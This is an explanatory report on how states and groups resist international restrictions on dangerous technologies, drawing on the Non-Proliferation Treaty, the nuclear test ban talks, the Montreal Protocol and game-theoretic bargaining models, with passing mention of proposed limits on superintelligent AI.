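# How states and groups resist international restrictions on dangerous technologies, and what it takes to overcome them

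## What the restrictions are and why states can refuse them

On 10 September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India voted no and announced that it would not sign. A month earlier it had blocked the same text at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiates arms treaties by consensus, so Australia took the text to the Assembly. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states with nuclear technology, including India, have all ratified it. "You are giving us a veto we do not want," India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said in IPS's *India, Pakistan Unite against Test Ban Treaty* (1996). By August 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, according to Gungor's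 *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026). Nine of the 44 had not, so it still has no legal force.

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous technologies for centuries. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed to ban poisoned bullets in 1675, states signed treaties on poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, and current proposals would also restrict superintelligent AI. A *restriction* is an international rule that bans or limits building, holding, testing or spreading a technology. An *enforcer* is the state, coalition or body that tries to make others comply with it. A *holdout* is a state or group that refuses to join, or joins only on its own terms. This report examines who can refuse a restriction, how they do it, and what an enforcer can do about it.

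### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions act at different points in the life of a weapon, and refusing one kind has different consequences from refusing another.

| Kind | What it limits | Example | Who stands outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Who may acquire the technology | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined; North Korea left |
| Ban on making and holding | Production and stockpiles | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | The United States, Russia and China |
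| Numerical limit | How many weapons each side keeps | New START, between the United States and Russia | It expired in February 2026 with no successor |
| Test ban | Trial explosions | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs |
| Ban on use | Use in war, while leaving states free to own the weapon | Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 | Several powers joined but kept the right to answer gas with gas |
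| Export control | Sales to other countries | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Every state outside a club of about 35 suppliers |

Unlike the other restrictions, export controls do not require the buyers' agreement. The suppliers set the rules among themselves, and a state they refuse to supply can resist only by building the technology itself or finding another seller. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call such arrangements security cartels because many of the members own the weapons they decline to sell.

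### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a worked example

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state can refuse even the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the most important restriction now in force. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Those five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they keep a right to civilian nuclear power, and every party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. India first tested a device in 1974, so it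 could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which needs the votes of all five recognised nuclear states.

A state that never signs takes on none of these duties. Customary law, the rules that bind all states because states have long followed them as law, might still bind it. In *Going, Going, Gone?*, Evans (2021) doubts that customary law prohibits acquiring nuclear weapons, though at least one other scholar has argued that the ban is now so basic that no state may depart from it. In Evans's view, India, Pakistan and Israel break no general rule of law by keeping their arsenals.

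Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and its reasons, but it does not need the Council's approval. Evans calls these requirements relatively weak. The United States relied on similar clauses to quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A government can also do much of the work towards a bomb without leaving the treaty. Evans reports wide though not universal support for reading the ban on "manufacture" to cover only building a bomb or, at most, its key parts. During the negotiations the Soviet Union proposed banning preparations to manufacture as well, but the United States rejected the proposal.

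Enforcement is weaker still. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish anyone. Its 35-member board refers suspected breaches to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, even against states that never signed the NPT. The Council's five permanent members are the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and each can veto action against itself or a friend. The treaty gives no state the right to attack a violator on its own authority, as JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) stresses in its commentary on the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

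Parties can also refuse restrictions from inside the treaty, because its review conferences work by consensus. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that delegates deadlocked each time over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. The 2026 text failed even though negotiators had already cut its reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and all mention of North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, but the think tank BASIC sees a deeper strain because governments increasingly treat its promises on disarmament, civilian nuclear power and non-proliferation as separate, when each was made in exchange for the others.

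### When one holdout matters

Nuclear testing nearly stopped even though India's refusal helped keep the test ban treaty out of force. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, the head of the test ban organisation said in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty's drafters let any one of 44 states keep it from taking force, but the restraint on testing did not depend on all 44 joining.

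How much a holdout matters depends largely on how each country's choice affects the total harm. Every country that gives up landmines removes some danger, whatever its neighbours do. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines, although three of the largest military powers stayed out. Among rivals, one refusal can lead to another. Pakistan hinted in 1996 that it might sign the test ban, then refused because India had refused. India cited the weapons programmes of "countries around us". When a treaty has only two parties, either can end it. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty lapsed three years later.

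The hardest case is a technology that would let a single project harm everyone, such as an engineered germ that spreads between people or, according to those who want it banned, a superintelligent AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" concerns the possibility of such a technology. Economists call restricting it a weakest-link problem because everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. Even if 190 states comply, one that refuses can still endanger everyone. Signing a treaty also gives little assurance without inspection. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed germ weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

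### What the historical record shows

Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Lamberth is a former associate fellow there. They surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and counted an attempt as successful if states actually held back, whatever its legal status. Of the 44 attempts in their summary table, they judged 26 successful or mostly so and six outright failures. The other 12 were short-lived, had mixed results, could not be judged, or collapsed after the Cold War.

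They explain the pattern with two conditions. First, governments must want the restriction, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they find it. Second, the restriction must be workable. States need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the practical ability to comply, and some way to see whether others are complying, and the number of countries whose agreement is essential must be small enough.

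A weapon's military value matters most in whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but far more useful in war, so states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons. Simple, total bans worked better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. The limits on submarine warfare and on bombing undefended cities both failed because commanders found them hard to obey once war came. A loophole can be enough to defeat a ban. The 1899 ban covered gas in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters in the First World War. Complicated rules lasted between the United States and the Soviet Union, however, because only two governments had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime.

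Legal force made little or no difference, but fear of retaliation in kind did. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, though never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

The tally overstates how often restrictions overcome serious resistance. Several of the successes ban weapons from places where few governments had much use for them, including the moon, Antarctica and the seabed. The tally also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, and Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that arms control is the exception. In 2022 they rated the limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals a success, but the last of those limits has since expired. The survey supports the narrower claim that states hold to restrictions when the weapon is of modest use or when they expect a rival to retaliate in kind, and are most likely to refuse when neither is true.

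### Four reasons to refuse

A government may refuse a restriction because it wants to be paid and would accept if offered enough. It may want the capability itself, for war, influence or prestige. It may fear for its safety, because a rival already has the weapon or because giving it up would invite attack. Or it may not believe the technology is dangerous, in which case it sees the restriction as a sacrifice with no benefit, and perhaps as a way to keep latecomers behind. Disbelief is most likely with new technologies. Scharre and Lamberth note that governments did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

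The enforcer's best response depends on why a state refuses. Payment can persuade a government that wants money, and a credible guarantee of protection may persuade one that fears for its security. A government that doubts the danger needs evidence, and payment or protection does little to persuade it. A government determined to have the weapon may take the payment and keep building.

From outside, though, refusals with different motives can look the same. India's refusal of the nuclear test ban in 1996 could have had several. The United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996) reports its diplomats' objections that the ban set no timetable for disarmament and still allowed non-explosive testing, which the established nuclear powers could do and India probably could not. In the General Assembly they spoke of security. Diplomats in New Delhi told The Independent that a ban would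 lock in China's lead, and the newspaper also described a revival of nationalist and anti-colonial feeling. Holding out for payment seems the least likely motive. When a reporter raised talk of foreign help with India's security concerns, Ghose replied that abolishing nuclear weapons would protect India best. India tested again two years later, which is consistent with both fear and ambition.

Iran's threats to leave the NPT are as hard to interpret. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a withdrawal bill in March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel began a new round of strikes. Their stated reason was fear, or at least grievance, with one of them saying in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty had not protected the country from attack. Analysts in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation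 treaty?* (2026) saw the threats mainly as a bid for concessions from Washington and Europe. One added that foreign governments would take an exit as a sign that Tehran wanted the bomb, or at least the option of building one. Iran had not left by mid-November, when a senior member of parliament still called withdrawal a national demand in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

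Governments also have reasons to disguise their motives. A government that wants payment gets more if others believe it wants the weapon, and one that wants the weapon gains time by seeming open to offers.

### Two forms of resistance

Holdouts resist in two main ways. *Extractive bargaining* means refusing a restriction, or threatening to build the technology, to get something in return for giving way, such as cash, reactors, trade, relief from sanctions or a promise of protection. *Deterrence* means preventing an action by threatening consequences that outweigh its benefit. A holdout deters an enforcer by making sanctions or an attack look worse than living with the refusal.

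Enforcers also use threats, often for *compellence*, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined for using a threat to make another actor do something or give something up. Demanding that a state dismantle a weapons programme is compellence, whereas warning it not to start one is deterrence. Schelling thought compellence was harder, partly because the target has to give way publicly. An enforcer that acts only after a programme has begun therefore has the harder task, while the holdout needs only to deter.

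Armed groups and companies can use both methods too. The NPT binds governments, and its inspections cover nuclear activity on a state's territory or under its control, so the treaty constrains an armed group or a company only if a government is able and willing to police it. An armed group that had seized dangerous material could offer to sell it back, or threaten reprisals against anyone who came to take it. A company could threaten to move its laboratories abroad unless it won an exemption, or make itself so useful to an economy or an army that closing it would do the government too much harm. Commercial interests can also influence a state's own decision to refuse. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information.

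## Holding out for better terms

A government may refuse a restriction that would leave it better off, hoping the others will offer better terms. This is the mildest kind of extractive bargaining, since the government only has to withhold its signature and wait.

Most theorists of international cooperation in the 1980s worried about cheating. They compared arms control to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by breaking a deal while the other keeps it, but both lose if both break it. Cooperation can survive in this game if the players expect to deal with each other for long enough to fear retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first agree on which deal to keep. A treaty can be written in many ways, and governments rank them differently. His model combines both problems and shows that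 when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to keep but harder to reach.

### Two states and two deals

Fearon gives every possible treaty a number z between 0 and 1. State 1 gets a benefit of z a year from the treaty and state 2 gets 1 − z, so one state's gain is the other's loss. Only two treaties are available, x and y. State 1 prefers x, which is larger, and state 2 prefers y, but both prefer either treaty to none.

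The game has two phases. In the first, each state decides how long to hold out. Whichever gives in first gets the deal it likes less, and until then both suffer from having no deal. In the second phase, each decides whether to comply with the deal. A state that cheats does better than it would by complying, until the other side notices. After that, both abandon the deal for good.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
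|---|---|---|
| x, y | The deal state 1 prefers and the deal state 2 prefers | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| z | Whichever deal they choose | 0.6 or 0.4 |
| c1, c2 | Yearly cost to state 1 and state 2 of having no deal | 0.1 each |
| a | Yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies | 10 |
| Δ | Time before the other side notices cheating and responds | Varies |
| r | Discount rate, or how quickly future benefits lose value | 5% or 2% a year |

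The second phase comes first in the analysis, because nobody will fight over a deal that will not last. If state 1 complies for ever, the deal is worth z/r to it today. If it cheats, it collects a until the other side responds, and then pays c1 a year for ever, which is worth [a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1·e^(−rΔ)]/r. State 1 complies if z/r is at least as large. State 2 makes the same comparison with its own share, 1 − z, so the deal holds only if

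rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)] }

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and min picks the smaller of the two values, which belongs to the state with more reason to cheat. A deal is therefore easier to keep when governments care about the future, violations are detected quickly, cheating gains little and having no deal hurts. With the values in the table and a discount rate of 5%, the state with the worse deal will comply only if the other side would catch it cheating within about a year. At 2%, the limit is about two and a half years. More lopsided deals require much faster detection. If z were 0.9, state 2 would get only 0.1 a year, and at 5% state 1 would have to catch it within five months.

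If neither deal passes this test, governments have no reason to bargain in earnest, and they either hold talks for show or don't talk at all. If only one passes, they have nothing to bargain over. Hard bargaining is therefore a sign that both sides think they can police the result. Fearon warns that studies of actual negotiations understate the problem of cheating, because cases where no deal could be policed never reach serious negotiation.

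### Why lasting deals take longer

When both deals pass the test, the state that wins gains the yearly difference between them for as long as the deal lasts, which is worth (x − y)/r today. In the example, that is 4 at a discount rate of 5% and 10 at 2%. Each year that state 1 holds out, it forgoes the 0.4 it could have by giving in and loses 0.1 from having no deal, a total loss of 0.5. State 2 is in the same position.

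Neither state can afford to be predictable. If state 2 knew when state 1 would give in, it would either wait slightly longer or concede at once. In every equilibrium with delay (an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing), each state therefore concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. At 5%, that rate is 12.5% a year, because a 12.5% chance of a prize worth 4 is worth 0.5, exactly what a year of waiting costs. With both states conceding at 12.5%, the standoff ends at a rate of 25% a year and lasts four years on average. In general, if the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

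(x − y) / ( r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)] )

In the example, this comes to 0.2/r, which is 4 years if r is 5% and 10 years if r is 2%. The delay is shorter if having no deal hurts more. Raising c1 and c2 from 0.1 to 1 cuts the 4 years to about 17 months.

This waiting is pure waste. At a discount rate of 5%, each state could expect benefits worth 10 if the two tossed a coin on the first day to decide which gives in. If they wait each other out, each can expect 8, the same as it would get by giving in immediately.

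The discount rate also reflects how long governments expect a deal to last. If a war or a change of government will probably end it, its later benefits count for little. States therefore hold out longer over the terms of a deal they expect to last. Fearon points to border disputes such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, where any settlement would be more or less permanent and the dispute has lasted decades. By contrast, central banks that want to steady a currency usually agree quickly, because the chance to act will soon be gone. Bans on dangerous technologies are usually meant to be permanent, which gives states a reason to hold out over their terms.

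So far each state knows how much the other suffers from having no deal, and the model does not show who will win. In a second version, each knows only its own loss and that the other's is between 1 and 2, and the winner gets the whole benefit. A state with loss c holds out for (1/r)·ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years. With r at 5%, a state with a loss of 2 gives in at once, one with a loss of 1.5 waits about eight years, and one with a loss of 1.1 waits 34. The state that loses less without a deal is the stronger bargainer, and it shows this by waiting. An enforcer usually fears the technology more than the holdout does, which makes it the weaker bargainer on this measure, even if it has the stronger army.

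The model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually split the difference. In standard models where two sides can trade any offers and have no secrets, they agree at once. If they have secrets, a tough government may have to delay to show that it is tough, but theorists have found equilibria both with and without delay. Fearon defends the two-deal version by arguing that real talks often look like a contest of endurance, and that a government that has scraped together support at home for one offer may find it hard to do so for another.

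His evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody can measure a government's discount rate directly, so he compares broad types of agreement. His best case is the early Cold War arms race, which others had explained by fear of cheating or by a lack of any common interest. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power cheaply. Dulles thought the race was costly and expected the other side to tire of it first. The Soviet Union kept going for more than thirty years. (The standoff over Iran in 2026 became a waiting contest of the same sort.)

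### Three inspections or seven

In October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on ending all nuclear tests, and they went on to haggle over how many inspections to allow each year. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water, but an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In August 1960 it offered three inspections a year against an American proposal of 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and in November 1961 it withdrew the offer.

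Washington had based its early figures on a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Dean (1963) recalled telling his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, that this meant 12 inspections if Soviet scientists were right about the number of tremors and up to 20 if American scientists were. He said he could go down to eight or ten because detection was improving, but not to two or three. Dean argued that nobody would dare to use the last inspection, so three would in practice amount to one. Kuznetsov nevertheless told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had offered three, which Dean denied.

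By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was again prepared to accept two or three. In April the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described it as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had already hinted that he might withdraw even his offer of two or three. According to War on the Rocks, both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

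In the end the governments dropped the question. In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and the three powers signed one in Moscow 21 days after talks began there (ADST, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2016). Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, her history of the test ban talks, counts this as a partial defeat. Testing continued underground, out of the public's sight, and the laboratories used it to develop new weapons for three more decades. States did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996.

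Fearon's model explains only part of this. The two sides got within one or two inspections of each other, and the model predicts only a short delay when the deals are that close. The dispute was probably about more than the number. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would spy. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories opposed a complete ban, and any treaty needed the Senate's consent. Some of the people arguing over the number would probably have rejected a treaty with any number of inspections. Fearon stresses that the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's tests in the air and resume its own.

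### Members a treaty cannot do without

When more than two parties are negotiating, a holdout risks being left out of a deal among the others. Fearon notes that this risk, like a high discount rate, makes states settle sooner. When British objections stalled talks on the European single market in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

A state whose signature is essential can hold out without fear of losing its place to another. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to its backers and needs ten particular signatures. Once nine countries have signed, the tenth can ask for nearly all of the 100. All ten can see this, so each would like to sign last, and together they may demand far more than the treaty is worth. If any ten of fifteen countries would do, a country that asks too much loses its place to another.

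A treaty's entry-into-force rule sets which countries must ratify it before it binds anyone, so drafters decide through this rule how many countries are in a strong position to hold out for better terms.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Its three negotiating powers | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
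| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Any 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption | 1987 | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 countries | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 countries listed by name | 1996 | Not in force |

Most delegations to the talks on the 1996 test ban wanted a looser rule than the list of 44 states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Johnson, who reported on the negotiations from Geneva, records that Japan suggested any 30 ratifications, Australia 60, and Sweden 40 including the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States also insisted that the five ratify, but proposed that countries that had ratified could meet after two years and waive the remaining conditions. Britain, Russia and China wanted a rule that would also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states outside the NPT.

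The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, was short of time and under pressure from those three governments. His draft of May 1996 required ratification by all 37 countries that would host a main earthquake-monitoring station or a laboratory for the treaty's detection network before the treaty could take effect. He meant this as a placeholder, but Russia said it was satisfied and treated the text as final. On 20 June he proposed letting the treaty take effect after five years with 75 ratifications, but Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected this. On 26 June India, one of the 37, withdrew its stations from the network. At a meeting that evening the British ambassador reportedly told India's ambassador that her country was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and she replied that India was no longer a colony.

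The final rule lists 44 members of the conference that had nuclear reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all of them have ratified it (Hansard 1996). If they have not done so within three years, the states that have ratified may hold a conference to speed up ratification, but it cannot waive this requirement. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 13 such conferences between 1999 and 2023.

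India wanted the test ban treaty to take effect only after every party had committed itself to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, which the nuclear powers were never going to accept. Thirteen other non-aligned countries sought milder wording on disarmament in the preamble instead. India would not join them, and the Western nuclear powers refused to strengthen the preamble unless India first promised to sign, according to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

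Britain, China and Russia also held out, and they got the terms they wanted because nobody wanted a test ban without them. Johnson doubts that Russia would have walked away, and if she is right, Ramaker gave in to a bluff. A former American official told her that Moscow had sent a message suggesting that the five nuclear powers sign the treaty among themselves if the talks failed.

Some British officials had expected a strict rule to bring India in. They reasoned that Pakistan would sign if it knew that the treaty could not bind it before it bound India, and that India would hate to be left alone outside. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia, warned in June 1996 that the rule would instead make signing an explosive issue in Indian politics. Neither country has signed. The rule also gave a veto to governments that were not its main targets. The nine missing ratifications include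 those of the United States, whose Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Since nearly every country has stopped testing anyway, the nine lose almost nothing by having no deal and, in Fearon's terms, have little reason to hurry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a looser rule for entry into force can put pressure on holdouts. The treaty was due to take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States, and Americans would have had no say in its governing bodies if their country stayed out. Johnson credits this argument with helping the Clinton administration win over the Senate, which consented to ratification days before the deadline.

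A majority can also leave a stalled forum, which Johnson (2013) calls a "bypass operation" in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*. The governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty did this, as did Australia when it took the test ban treaty to the General Assembly, but India kept its veto over that treaty's entry into force.

### Egypt's linkage

Egypt has made joining the Chemical Weapons Convention conditional on a step that only Israel can take. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 even though Israel had not joined. But when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, Egypt refused to sign unless Israel joined the NPT, and it urged other Arab governments to do the same. Egyptian forces had used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and some governments suspected that Egypt still had a stockpile, although Cairo denied it. The condition may therefore have been a bargaining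 position, a cover for keeping the weapons, or both.

Egypt's refusal to join the Chemical Weapons Convention has not changed Israel's position. The convention needed only 65 ratifications, so it took effect without Egypt. Most Arab states joined over the following years, and Syria did so in 2013 under threat of an American attack. Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, but evidently not enough to change Egypt's mind.

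The NPT gave Egypt a better opening. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in the spring of 1995 its members had to decide by majority vote whether to make it permanent. The United States wanted permanence and hoped to avoid a divisive vote. Egypt said it could not support a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside. On 11 May the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote and adopted a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, did not name Israel but called on every state in the region to join the NPT and to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

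The supporters of permanence probably had their majority already, which helps explain why Egypt got so little. It received a promise about the future, and once the extension was permanent Egypt had nothing left to withhold. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but in November of that year the United States announced that it could not take place. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013, and the 2015 review conference failed over the same dispute. According to Johnson, Egypt had also favoured a strict entry-into-force rule for the test ban because it wanted to bind Israel. Egypt signed that treaty in 1996 and is one of the nine countries that have yet to ratify it.

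### Making it worthwhile to join

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties draw in nearly every country and others achieve little, most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He starts from the premise that countries are free to stay out, so a treaty has to make joining and complying worthwhile for each member.

A simplified version of his argument has 100 identical countries. Cutting a pollutant costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 96.5. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, but four that cut together gain 0.5 each. If one of the four drops out, the other three would lose by continuing and so stop as well, which gives all four a reason to stay. A fifth would pay 3.5 to gain 1, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with four members, and the other 96 countries benefit without paying.

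A *minimum-participation clause*, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined, solves this only if countries believe the others would let the treaty fail. If the clause requires all 100, any country that refuses destroys the treaty for itself as well. But the last country to join knows that the other 99 would each still gain 95.5 by going ahead without it, so the threat is not believable.

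Barrett found that the clause works much better alongside a penalty on outsiders. Suppose members stop trading with non-members, and trade between any two countries is worth 0.05 to each. When 75 have joined, a country that stays out loses 3.75 in trade with them. If it joins, it loses only 1.2 in trade with the 24 still outside. The difference, 2.55, is slightly more than the 2.5 it saves by not cutting pollution, so it joins, and the rest have even more reason to follow. With fewer than 75 members, a country does better by staying out. The clause can get enough countries to join together to pass this tipping point.

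The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined all these devices. It needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it could take effect without any particular developing country. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year after it took effect, and the ban was later extended to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts for ten years.

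China and India still refused to join. They used small amounts per person but expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people, and they argued that the rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Their future production could have cancelled out much of everyone else's cuts. In London in June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. It would have $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

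Trade penalties had been in force since January 1990 without persuading either country to join, so the money was probably the deciding factor. The sum was small relative to the problem. The United States had unusually strong reasons to pay, since a 1988 government study found that cutting the chemicals would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country acted. The penalties also cost little, because the goods they covered made up a small share of world trade and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. Few restrictions on weapons have had such favourable conditions.

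Each remedy can also go wrong. A participation threshold can create new holdouts, as the test ban's did. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only if ratified by industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia. Russia won a larger allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests and ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold low enough to avoid this may let a treaty take effect without the countries that matter most.

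Side payments can reward the behaviour they are meant to stop. Under a credit scheme linked to the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China and India earned so much by destroying a waste gas from refrigerant production that some had reason to produce more of it. Payment also does not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

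Trade penalties on outsiders work only if the outsiders need the trade and the members are willing to give it up. A large holdout can rely on its home market, trade with other holdouts, or retaliate. Members that do profitable business with the holdout may then quietly stop enforcing the penalty. The trade penalties proposed for countries that refuse limits on AI would have the same weakness.

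## Threatening to build in order to be paid

A government can hold out for concessions before it agrees to a treaty, and if it could build the banned weapon, it can also demand concessions for not building it. Analysts call the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly, without having built it, *latency*. For nuclear weapons, latency depends mainly on being able to make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in the core of a bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) recounts that in 1975 American intelligence analysts observed that several allies, including Australia, West Germany and Italy, had already used the prospect of a bomb to press Washington for concessions.

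### The price of restraint

The political scientist William Spaniel calls a deal of this kind "butter for bombs". *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models two states that divide something in dispute, such as territory or influence, in every period. One of them, the rising state, can pay to build a weapon that would win it a larger share from the next period on. Its rival can attack, let it build, or offer it a larger share now in return for not building.

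The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The disputed benefits are worth 1 each period. The rising state gets 0.3 without the bomb and 0.5 with it, and building has a one-time cost k of 0.5. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit today, and receiving 1 every period forever is worth 10 today. The bomb would shift 0.2 a period from the rival to the rising state, starting next period, and that shift is worth 1.8 today. The outcome depends on how this figure compares with the costs of war and of building.

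| Case | Outcome | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The threat of attack is credible | The rising state does not build, and the rival pays nothing | A war that kept the rival's 0.7 for good would cost it less than 1.8 |
| The programme costs too much | The rising state does not build, and the rival pays nothing | Building costs more than 1.8 |
| Neither is true | The rival pays, and the rising state does not build | War costs more than 1.8, and building costs 0.5 |

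To find the price, suppose the rival offers a share x. If the rising state takes x and builds anyway, it gets x − k now and 0.5 in every later period. If it holds back, it gets x in every period. It prefers restraint if

x/(1 − δ) ≥ x − k + 0.5δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to x ≥ 0.5 − k(1 − δ)/δ

With these numbers, the rival must offer at least 0.44 each period. Both sides then do better than if the bomb is built.

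| | Value to the rising state | Value to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, bomb built | 4.30 | 5.20 | 9.50 |
| Payment, no bomb | 4.44 | 5.56 | 10.00 |

The extra 0.5 is the cost saved by not building the bomb, and the two states share it. Neither has to trust the other, because neither gains by breaking the deal. At this price, the rising state does no better by taking the money and building than by holding back. If the rival stopped paying, it would keep 0.7 for one period and then face a nuclear-armed opponent. That is worth 5.20 to it, compared with 5.56 if it keeps paying.

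A state that threatens to build a bomb does not always gain when building becomes cheaper. If building cost only 0.1, the rising state would demand almost 0.49 a period. The rival would do better to keep its 0.7 for one more period and let the rising state build, which would leave the rising state with 4.70. If building cost 0.2, the rival would pay about 0.48 and the rising state would get 4.78. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) describes the same result in words. A state profits from the option only if it could bear the cost of building but would rather not. A treaty that makes weapons harder to build, for example by restricting exports of equipment, can therefore leave even the restricted state better off.

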